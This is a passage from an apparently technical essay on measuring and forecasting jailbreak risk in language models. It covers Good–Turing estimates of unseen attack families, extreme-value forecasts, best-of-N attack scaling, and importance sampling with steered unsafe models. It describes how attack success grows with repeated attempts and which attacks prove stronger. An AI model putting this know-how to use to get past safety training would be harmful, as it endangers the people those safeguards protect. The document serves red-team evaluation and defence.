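| Random, some with jailbreak text | 0–7.1% | 2.8–20.5% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Linked path | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% | 47.2–75.3% |
| Linked path ending near the target | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Adaptive | 0–7.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |

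With 100 questions, there are about nine billion possible conversations per target. Fifty draws are enough for a valid interval, because validity doesn't depend on the size of the space, but the interval is wide. If none of the 50 conversations fails, the interval is 0–7.1%. (The upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions.) Even the best possible result in this study is consistent with one dangerous conversation in 14. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need 3.7 million clean conversations for each target and rule.

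C3LLM is much more informative about weak models. If the judge was right, DeepSeek-R1 gave dangerous answers in most of the conversations that the random rule could produce with jailbreak texts. That rule carried the highest risk for DeepSeek-R1 but the lowest for Claude Sonnet 4, so a developer can't test with one rule and assume that the limit holds for the others.

The statistics remain valid under the adaptive rule. Each question depends on the model's earlier answers in the same conversation, but separate conversations are still independent draws. The limit then applies only to an attacker who follows exactly that rule.

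C3LLM also shows a gap between testing single prompts and testing conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4, in 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime target and rule, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the share of the same questions that got a dangerous answer when sent alone. Part of this gap exists because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. But Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues also found that models were more likely to answer a harmful question when other questions, even unrelated ones, surrounded it.

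### Why clean tests do not reach a failure rate of zero

To ask how probable it is that the failure rate is zero, we need a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed before testing. Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*, the belief after testing. If the prior spreads continuously over rates from 0 to 1 with density f(p), then after n clean independent tests

P(p ≤ b | n clean) = ∫₀ᵇ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp.

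With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, this equals 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1). It reaches 95% at about b = 3/n, so a tester with a flat prior can read the rule of three as a 95% probability that the failure rate is at most 3/n. At b = 0, however, the top integral is zero, so a tester with a continuous prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, however many clean tests they run.

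To allow for zero, the prior has to put some weight w on p = 0 itself and spread the remaining 1 − w over positive rates. The posterior is then

P(p = 0 | n clean) = w / (w + (1 − w) × ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp).

The integral is the average chance of a clean run if failures are possible. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the posterior approaches 1 at a speed that depends on f. Suppose w is 1% and a million tests are clean. If f is flat, the integral is 1/(n + 1) and the posterior is 99.99%. If f instead gives equal weight to every order of magnitude from 10^−12 to 1, the integral is about 0.48 and the posterior is only 2.1%.

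The difference comes from how much weight each prior gives to tiny failure rates. A flat f gives all the rates below one in a million a combined probability of only one in a million, so a long clean run leaves zero as almost the only explanation. The tests can't show whether that assumption is right, because a million clean results are certain if the rate is zero and 99.9% likely if it is one in a billion.

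Testers who want to establish claim A therefore need other evidence for w. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that practices aimed at avoiding, removing and disproving bugs are evidence for a "probability of perfection", not for any particular small failure rate. A developer could gather such evidence for a form with a few menus. For a general-purpose model, Anthropic's statement that full robustness is "probably impossible" suggests that w is close to zero. Even p = 0 would establish claim A only if the test distribution could produce every possible prompt.

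### The same limit in aircraft and reactors

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit decades ago. Requirements for life-critical systems often capped the probability of failure at between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission.

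| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from bugs that developers had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

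Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so showing a median time to failure of 10^9 hours takes 10^9 hours without a failure. With a flat prior, almost the same formula holds for prompts. After a million clean prompts, the chance that the next million are all clean is about one half, and for the next billion it is about 0.1%.

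A strong prior would shorten the testing, but the prior itself needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all of n earlier products. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten successes.

Requirements have become stricter anyway. According to Littlewood and Strigini's later article, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10^7 demands, and that of the UK EPR, a newer reactor then proposed for Britain, at most once in 10^9. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

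Language models are easier to test in one respect, because prompts are short and testers can run many at once. At 1,000 prompts a second, a red team could send three billion in 35 days, enough for a bound of one in a billion if every answer were clean. Littlewood and Strigini noticed a similar change as computers became cheaper. Once testers can run enough tests, their confidence depends mainly on whether they can trust the test set-up and the judge.

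Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think it is infeasible to put a probability on design faults, and that demanding one wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Others cited the 1993 paper to defend certifying aircraft software without such a probability. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists either way. They think a calculation that shows little ground for confidence is still useful, because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

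A later approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*, does not require a complete prior. Testers state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst posterior that any prior consistent with them could give. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive an exact solution for the chance that the next m uses all succeed after k clean tests.

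Suppose testers can justify only 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. After a million clean tests, Salako and Muhammad's solution gives a worst-case chance of 36% that the next million prompts are also clean. Further clean tests can't raise this above 37%, because a rate of exactly one in a million remains consistent with the testers' belief. If their only justified belief were instead a 10% chance that the rate is exactly zero, the worst case would be 48% after a million clean tests and 99% after 100 million. Cautious testers can therefore learn much more from a long clean run if they have independent evidence that the system might be perfect, but such evidence is hard to find for a general-purpose language model.

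## Estimating the kinds of jailbreak not yet seen

A grid of known jailbreak types can't show which types it leaves out, but a red team that has found many jailbreaks can use them to estimate how much it is still missing. If nearly all its successes repeat a few familiar techniques, new techniques are probably rare in that kind of testing, but if every success uses a different technique, there are probably many more to find.

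### Sample coverage and missing mass

*Sample coverage* is the total probability of the kinds already in a sample. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all other kinds, which is also the chance that the next draw belongs to a new kind. The two add up to 1.

Sample coverage weights each kind of jailbreak by how often it turns up and ignores distance. It can therefore be high even if the sample misses many rare kinds, whereas a geometric cover can't miss anything. Suppose ten families of jailbreak account for 99.9% of successful attacks, and a million other families share the remaining 0.1%. A sample containing only the ten common families has a sample coverage of 99.9%, despite missing the other million. High sample coverage therefore supports a version of claim B but not claim A.

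The standard estimate of missing mass is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

To see why the estimate works, take n independent draws and a kind with probability p. All n draws miss this kind with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^n to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the estimate. These contributions differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare kind. A common kind contributes almost nothing to either, because a large sample will contain it many times. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic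 expert advice*, add up the differences over all kinds and prove that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

Suppose a red team has 10,000 successful attacks and sorts them into families, 40 of which contain only one attack. The estimated missing mass is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so about one in 250 further successes should come from a family the team has not seen.

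That is an estimate, and a guarantee needs a margin for bad luck. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs by McAllester, Schapire and Ortiz that the error is very likely to be of the order of √(1/n), up to logarithmic factors, for any distribution. In a version with explicit constants, the missing mass after N draws exceeds the estimate by at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

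with probability at least 1 − γ. The 1/N allows for the average error. The 2.42 is 1 + √2, rounded up. The 1 allows for a missing mass that is unusually far from its average, and the √2 for an unusual number of families that appear once.

For N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.1 percentage points. The red team can therefore guarantee only that the missing mass is below about 5.5%, almost 14 times the estimate. It would need about 1.6 million successful attacks to shrink the margin to 0.4 points.

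The margin is this wide because it must hold for every possible distribution. If the 40 families are a random selection from many rare ones, their number would typically vary by about six between samples, which moves the estimate by only 0.06 percentage points. The true missing mass is then probably close to 0.4%, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about how rare jailbreaks are distributed.

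### How many kinds are left

The missing mass can be small even when a very large number of kinds remain unseen. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them different, and 14,376 of those appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 1.6%, so a newly discovered play should consist almost entirely of words he had used elsewhere. But the statisticians Efron and Thisted found that the same counts were consistent with at least 35,000 more words that he knew and didn't use, in an analysis described in *The Statistical Compass* (2026).

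Estimating how many new kinds a longer search would find takes more than the count of kinds seen once. Let f₁ be that count, f₂ the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. If the search continues until it has t times as many further draws, a formula due to Good and Toulmin predicts

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

new kinds. For t up to 1, which at most doubles the sample, this usually works well. Beyond that, the powers of t grow quickly and magnify any chance variation in the counts. Suppose that 15 families in the red team's sample appear twice, 8 three times and 5 four times. For another 10,000 successes, the first four terms predict 28 new families. For another 30,000 they predict −204, and later terms can be larger still.

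Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu showed in 2016 that smoothing the series, which reduces the weight of its later terms, allows longer predictions. Their method works for values of t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and they proved that no method that works for every distribution can go much further. The logarithm is about 9 for 10,000 successes and about 14 for a million, so a hundred times as much data extends the forecast by only half. A red team can predict what several more months of the same testing would find, but not the total number of families that exist.

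### Choosing where to search next

Missing mass can also help a red team decide how to use its remaining budget. Bubeck and colleagues started from a problem in power grids, where operators have a few tens of minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. Several random generators propose faults, and finding the same one twice is worthless. The best generator to use next is the one most likely to propose a dangerous fault not yet found.

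Their algorithm, Good-UCB, estimates this for each generator. It counts the dangerous items that have appeared only once in total and came from that generator, then divides by the number of times it has used the generator. It adds a bonus that shrinks as the generator gets more use, and picks the generator with the highest total. Without the bonus, the algorithm could abandon a good generator after a short unlucky run.

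A red team could compare a role-play generator and a translation generator in the same way. If role-play has produced 10 families seen only once in 2,000 attempts, the estimated chance that its next attempt finds a new family is 0.5%. If translation has produced 2 such families in 200 attempts, its estimate is 1%, so the next attempts should use translation, even though role-play has found more.

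Bubeck and colleagues proved that, as the number of items grows, Good-UCB finds the dangerous ones as fast as a strategy that knows how many of them each generator has left. The proof assumes that no two generators can produce the same dangerous item and that all generators draw uniformly from sets of the same size. Their experiments suggest that the method also works well when these assumptions fail. But each generator's probabilities have to stay fixed, which rules out an attack program that learns from its failures.

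### Software fuzzing

The closest precedent for estimating undiscovered jailbreaks comes from *fuzzing*, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a wildlife survey and the path it takes through the software as its species. Ecologists' methods for estimating undiscovered species can then be used to estimate untested behaviour.

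In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that reads image files. It never crashed the library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by exactly two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

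The last row bounds the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when testing has found none. An input that crashes the software in a new way counts as a new species, so the chance of a new crash can't exceed the chance of a new species. Böhme argues that testing can therefore show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood, which rises as the campaign goes on. He adds that all such statements apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

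Estimates of the number of undiscovered paths were less accurate. A standard formula, f₁²/(2f₂), gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths after 12 hours and 107 after 24. In the remaining six days, AFL found roughly 300 more, almost three times the 24-hour estimate.

The plain Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high. If testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths, one input can add many new kinds at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach a block no other input reaches. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

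On eight real programs, this method's typical error was about a fifth of the plain estimate's. But when Lee and Böhme tried it on four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, it still overstated the chance of finding a bug by average factors of about 40 to 350, because most new code contains no bug. These overestimates err on the safe side, but they would keep engineers testing long after the risk had become acceptable.

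### When the search learns from its results

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption by keeping any input that reaches new code and altering it to make later inputs. A bug that was almost unreachable at the start becomes easier to find once AFL has an input that gets close to it.

In 2018, Böhme found reasonably small errors even with AFL, though one forecast was far too low. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the image library's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns, and that an engineer who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

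Correcting for adaptation has proved difficult. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzers. One gave values at least 100 times too low on every program. The other two typically gave values 30 to 70 times too high, with Lee and Böhme's own estimator the more accurate of the two.

Red-teamers also adapt. Someone who gets a partial answer will rework that prompt instead of drawing a fresh one, so the chance of reaching a particular jailbreak rises during the campaign. An estimate based on the families that appear once in the early results would then understate what the same people could find with another week.

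### The cost of the next bug

Further searching also becomes steadily less productive. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional bug. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times and assumed that machines could share their discoveries without overhead, so a real search would need more machines.

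For example, suppose a program has infinitely many bugs, and an input triggers the first with probability one in 1,000, the second with probability one in 10,000, the third with probability one in 100,000, and so on. After n tests, the testers will probably have found the bugs with probabilities well above 1/n. To find one more, they need about ten times as many tests. The missing mass falls tenfold with each bug they find, but infinitely many bugs remain.

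If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a red team that stops finding new families would probably need several times its whole budget to find the next one. An attacker who uses the same methods would need as much, but this estimate doesn't apply to other methods, because the probability of finding each bug depends on how the search generates its inputs.

### Who decides what a family is

Software assigns each of a fuzzer's inputs to a path, but people have to choose the families for jailbreaks, and the estimate depends heavily on their choice. If every distinct prompt is its own family, almost every family appears once and the estimated missing mass is close to 100%. If the only families are "role-play" and "everything else", the estimate will be zero after a few successes of each.

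Published research has no agreed set of families. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from security papers. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 groups, which they sorted into 507 types. One well-known attack, which searches for strings of odd-looking tokens, had 29 different names. Sixty of the types each covered at least ten distinct techniques, and one covered 126. A red team that counted groups would therefore find a very different number of one-offs than a team that counted types.

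A few sorting errors can distort the estimate. A human check of 200 of the classifications found 16 mistakes. In the example with 10,000 successes, the 0.4% estimate comes entirely from 40 attacks. Misclassifying 40 common attacks into otherwise empty families could produce the same estimate even if no rare families existed.

Iyer and colleagues also report that in recent years about 18% of newly reported attacks have been new enough to extend the taxonomy. Researchers publish attacks partly because they are new, so the same attacks would make up a different share of what a red team or a group of users produced. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the missing mass for either group.

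Families can also reflect the testers' own plan. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* compares attack families, which are the methods the testers chose to run. With enough successes from each, the estimate for unseen families would be zero, because every attack would belong to a planned method.

### Repeated and missing successes

Attackers reuse prompts that work. If every red-teamer sent each successful prompt at least twice, no family would appear exactly once, and the estimated missing mass would be zero no matter how many families remained unseen.

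Lee and Böhme's correction suggests counting people instead of prompts. Suppose 40 red-teamers work separately, and six of them each find at least one jailbreak family that nobody else finds. The estimated chance that a 41st would find a new family is then 6/40, or 15%. Repetition and adaptation within one person's work no longer matter. But the red-teamers must not share ideas, and the 41st must resemble the others in skill and budget. Even then, an estimate from 40 people is rough.

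A more basic difficulty is that well-defended models produce few successes. The public bounty before Fable 5's release yielded two jailbreaks from about 100,000 attempts. If the two belonged to different families, the estimated missing mass among successes is 2/2, or 100%, and the testers would have learned almost nothing about which families exist. Dividing by attempts instead gives an estimated 0.002% chance that the next attempt succeeds with a jailbreak from a new family.

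If none of n attempts succeeds, dividing the number of kinds seen once by n gives an estimate of zero, which is far too optimistic. Lee and Böhme avoid this by pretending that one kind has appeared once, which gives 1/n. The rule of three gives a more cautious estimate of 3/n and doesn't require sorting jailbreaks into kinds.

Fuzzers avoid this problem by sorting harmless inputs into paths as well. A red team would need a similar way to sort harmless answers, so that any new kind of jailbreak also counted as a new kind of behaviour. Patterns of activations inside the model are one candidate. But the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak may produce only patterns that plain requests have already produced, in which case the bound that works for software would fail.

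### Small missing mass and large harm

Missing mass measures how often unseen families turn up, not how much harm they do. If the unseen 0.4% of successes each caused 1,000 times as much harm as the others, they would account for about 80% of the total harm. A universal jailbreak could easily be in this group, since finding one may take unusual skill and using it may unblock a whole class of requests.

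The share can also change as soon as testing ends. Suppose the 10,000 successes came from a million attempts, and the developer then blocks all the families that the red team found. If the repairs work perfectly and cause no new problems, the success rate should fall from 1% to about 0.004%, or 40 in a million. This forecast is useful because the rule of three would require testers to start counting again after the repairs. But the unseen families would then account for every remaining success. If someone publishes a technique from one of them, thousands of people can copy it, and that family becomes much more common than it was in testing.

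### Uses on language models so far

No one appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for jailbreaks, though researchers have used the method on other questions about language models. Kalai and Vempala use it to prove that, under some assumptions, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data must invent facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear there exactly once. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly asks models to name theorems, then uses a smoothed Good–Turing estimator to estimate how many more they could name.

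A red team that records every success, including repeats, could try the method on jailbreaks without running new attacks. It would sort the successes from the first half of a past campaign into families, predict how many new families appeared in the second half, and compare the prediction with the actual number.

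## Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts every refusal as one passed test, even though some refused prompts come much closer to working than others. A model might answer one of them harmfully once in 200 tries and another once in a billion, but a single refusal looks the same in both cases. Testers can tell them apart by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer is harmful. They can then use the highest probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

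A refused prompt's elicitation probability is often above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak technique, to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

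Judge errors could explain part of this rise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. With 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. In the repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the Qwen3 judge counted a success on half of the requests, while a judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted one on every request.

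### The riskiest prompt in a deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a five-step method to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts from a much smaller test set of m prompts.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to an *elicitation score*, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
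3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About i in every m prompts score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it on the other: ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast.

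The forecast estimates the *top 1/n quantile*, the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A deployment of n prompts should contain about one such prompt, so this quantile is a reasonable guess for the highest elicitation probability among them.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this type. They support this assumption with an analogy to how training loss falls with computing power, so the main evidence is how well the forecasts work.

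For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. If the trend is a straight line, every tenfold increase in n halves −ln p in this example.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10% (forecast) |
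| 1,000,000 | 32% (forecast) |
| 100,000,000 | 75% (forecast) |

A red team that sent each of these 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain one that causes a failure in about one of every ten attempts.

If the table continued, the forecast would approach 100%, because the extended line eventually reaches every score. The method can therefore estimate how large a deployment has to be before a prompt of a given strength appears, but it cannot forecast that no such prompt exists, so it cannot support claim A.

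### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would help with harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To reduce computation, the researchers defined p as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the maximum p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true maximum.

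They compared the straight line, which is fitted to the top ten elicitation scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so a single forecast is rough. The straight line's average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. More test prompts barely improved the log-normal method, which depends mostly on ordinary prompts. That method also tends to forecast too low, which matters more than the average errors show, because a developer who gets a low forecast may release a model that isn't ready.

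A model can reveal the same information in many sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest deployment prompt would be no worse than the riskiest test prompt. The keyword probabilities were much higher than those of the fixed sentences, which probably left less room for error. When no test prompt reached a probability of 50% but a deployment prompt did, the method forecast this 75% of the time.

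A deployment can also fail without any single prompt being very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, by drawing elicitation probabilities from the measured values and the extended line. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

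The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could write many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

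### Repeated attempts at the same request

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who make N independent attempts at each request, using a new random version of the attack each time. Its method, SABER, uses a small number of attempts to forecast ASR@N, the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within N attempts, for much larger N.

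Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. The request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. SABER assumes that θ varies between requests according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the survival probability over this distribution gives, for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on N.

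The exponent comes from the most resistant requests. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests are those with θ below about 1/N. Near zero, the height of the Beta curve is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the share of requests with θ below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are very resistant and that success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

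If testers have measured ASR@n for a small number of attempts n, they can eliminate C:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose that α is 0.4 and an attack breaks 50% of requests within 100 attempts. The formula then predicts that it will break 80% within 1,000 attempts and 92% within 10,000. To reach 99%, the unbroken share has to fall by a factor of 50, from 50% to 1%, which takes 100 × 50^(1/0.4), or about 1.8 million attempts per request. This number is very sensitive to α, falling to about 600,000 at α = 0.45 and rising to about 7 million at α = 0.35.

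Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack programs, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates, then gave SABER only 100 attempts per request. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that took each request's observed success rate as its true rate was wrong by 12.04 points, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER instead uses the requests that succeeded rarely to estimate how many of those with no successes would succeed with more attempts.

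The Beta assumption passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. SABER's largest error was a forecast about six points too low, and its forecasts tended to underestimate the attacker.

The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, wide enough to change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that randomly altered spelling and capitalisation did worse on the first attempt than one trained to write adversarial endings. The random program was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other program, according to one of the judges. Testing each attack only once per request would therefore have failed to identify the one that was more dangerous after many attempts.

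Like the straight-line forecast, SABER also assumes that every request can be broken with enough attempts. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a θ of exactly zero, so ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. If 2% of requests were truly unbreakable, the attacker in the example would never reach 99%, even with far more than 1.8 million attempts. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but testers would struggle to estimate that share because 100 attempts will almost always fail on a request with a one-in-a-million success rate, just as they would on an unbreakable one.

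### Whether the curve keeps its shape

Extrapolating from 100 attempts to nearly two million works only if the same power law holds all the way. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it can break down. With plain harmful requests, the unbroken share fell as a power of N, as in SABER. When they added adversarial text to the requests, it could fall exponentially:

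1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

Here ν plays the role of α. The new parameter μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe, and positive if every request has at least some minimum chance of breaking on each attempt. If that minimum were 1%, an attacker would need at most 459 attempts per request to break 99% of them, instead of 1.8 million.

The law that applies seems to depend on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Halder and colleagues found that growth stayed polynomial under attack for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, but not for Llama 3.2 3B. A developer who fitted a power law to results from plain requests could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker would achieve against a weak model.

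Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. In experiments on small open-weight models, the exponent rose with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, eventually only the hardest one is likely to be unbroken. The curve then follows that request's survival probability, (1 − θ)^N, which is exponential regardless of the other requests. When Biroli repeated the analysis on subsets of different sizes, the exponential stage began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

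In Biroli's model, θ follows roughly a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution. Both models were fitted to at most 100 attempts and then used to predict the unbroken share for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, Biroli's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta predictions. If the exponent keeps rising, SABER's long-range forecasts will be too low, which fits the direction of its errors. The attacker in the example would then need fewer than 1.8 million attempts.

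The absolute rates in these experiments are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. On one of the Qwen models, human reviewers judged only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge to be harmful. Biroli's predictions remained accurate with a stricter judge.

### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need elicitation probabilities as input, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. If a prompt elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

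*Importance sampling* avoids this problem by drawing answers from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers often, and then correcting for how its probabilities differ from the original model's. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the unsafe model does. Testers give each harmful answer in the sample a weight of P(x)/Q(x) and each harmless one a weight of zero, then average the weights. The expected value of this average is the original model's elicitation probability.

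Suppose the unsafe model answers harmfully half the time and the original model does so once in 10,000 times. Among 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate of harmful answers. The method works well only if the unsafe model's harmful answers resemble those the original would give. Otherwise a few answers with very large weights dominate the average.

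Wu and Hilton applied this idea to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a random input from a precisely defined distribution would make a specific token the model's most likely output. According to Pernice and Aranguri's summary, importance sampling worked best of the methods compared.

Angell and colleagues extended this method to whole answers to a given request. They made the unsafe model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the original model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than 10^−4. Some of their estimates,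 including one of 5 × 10^−12, are far below that, so this check couldn't confirm them.

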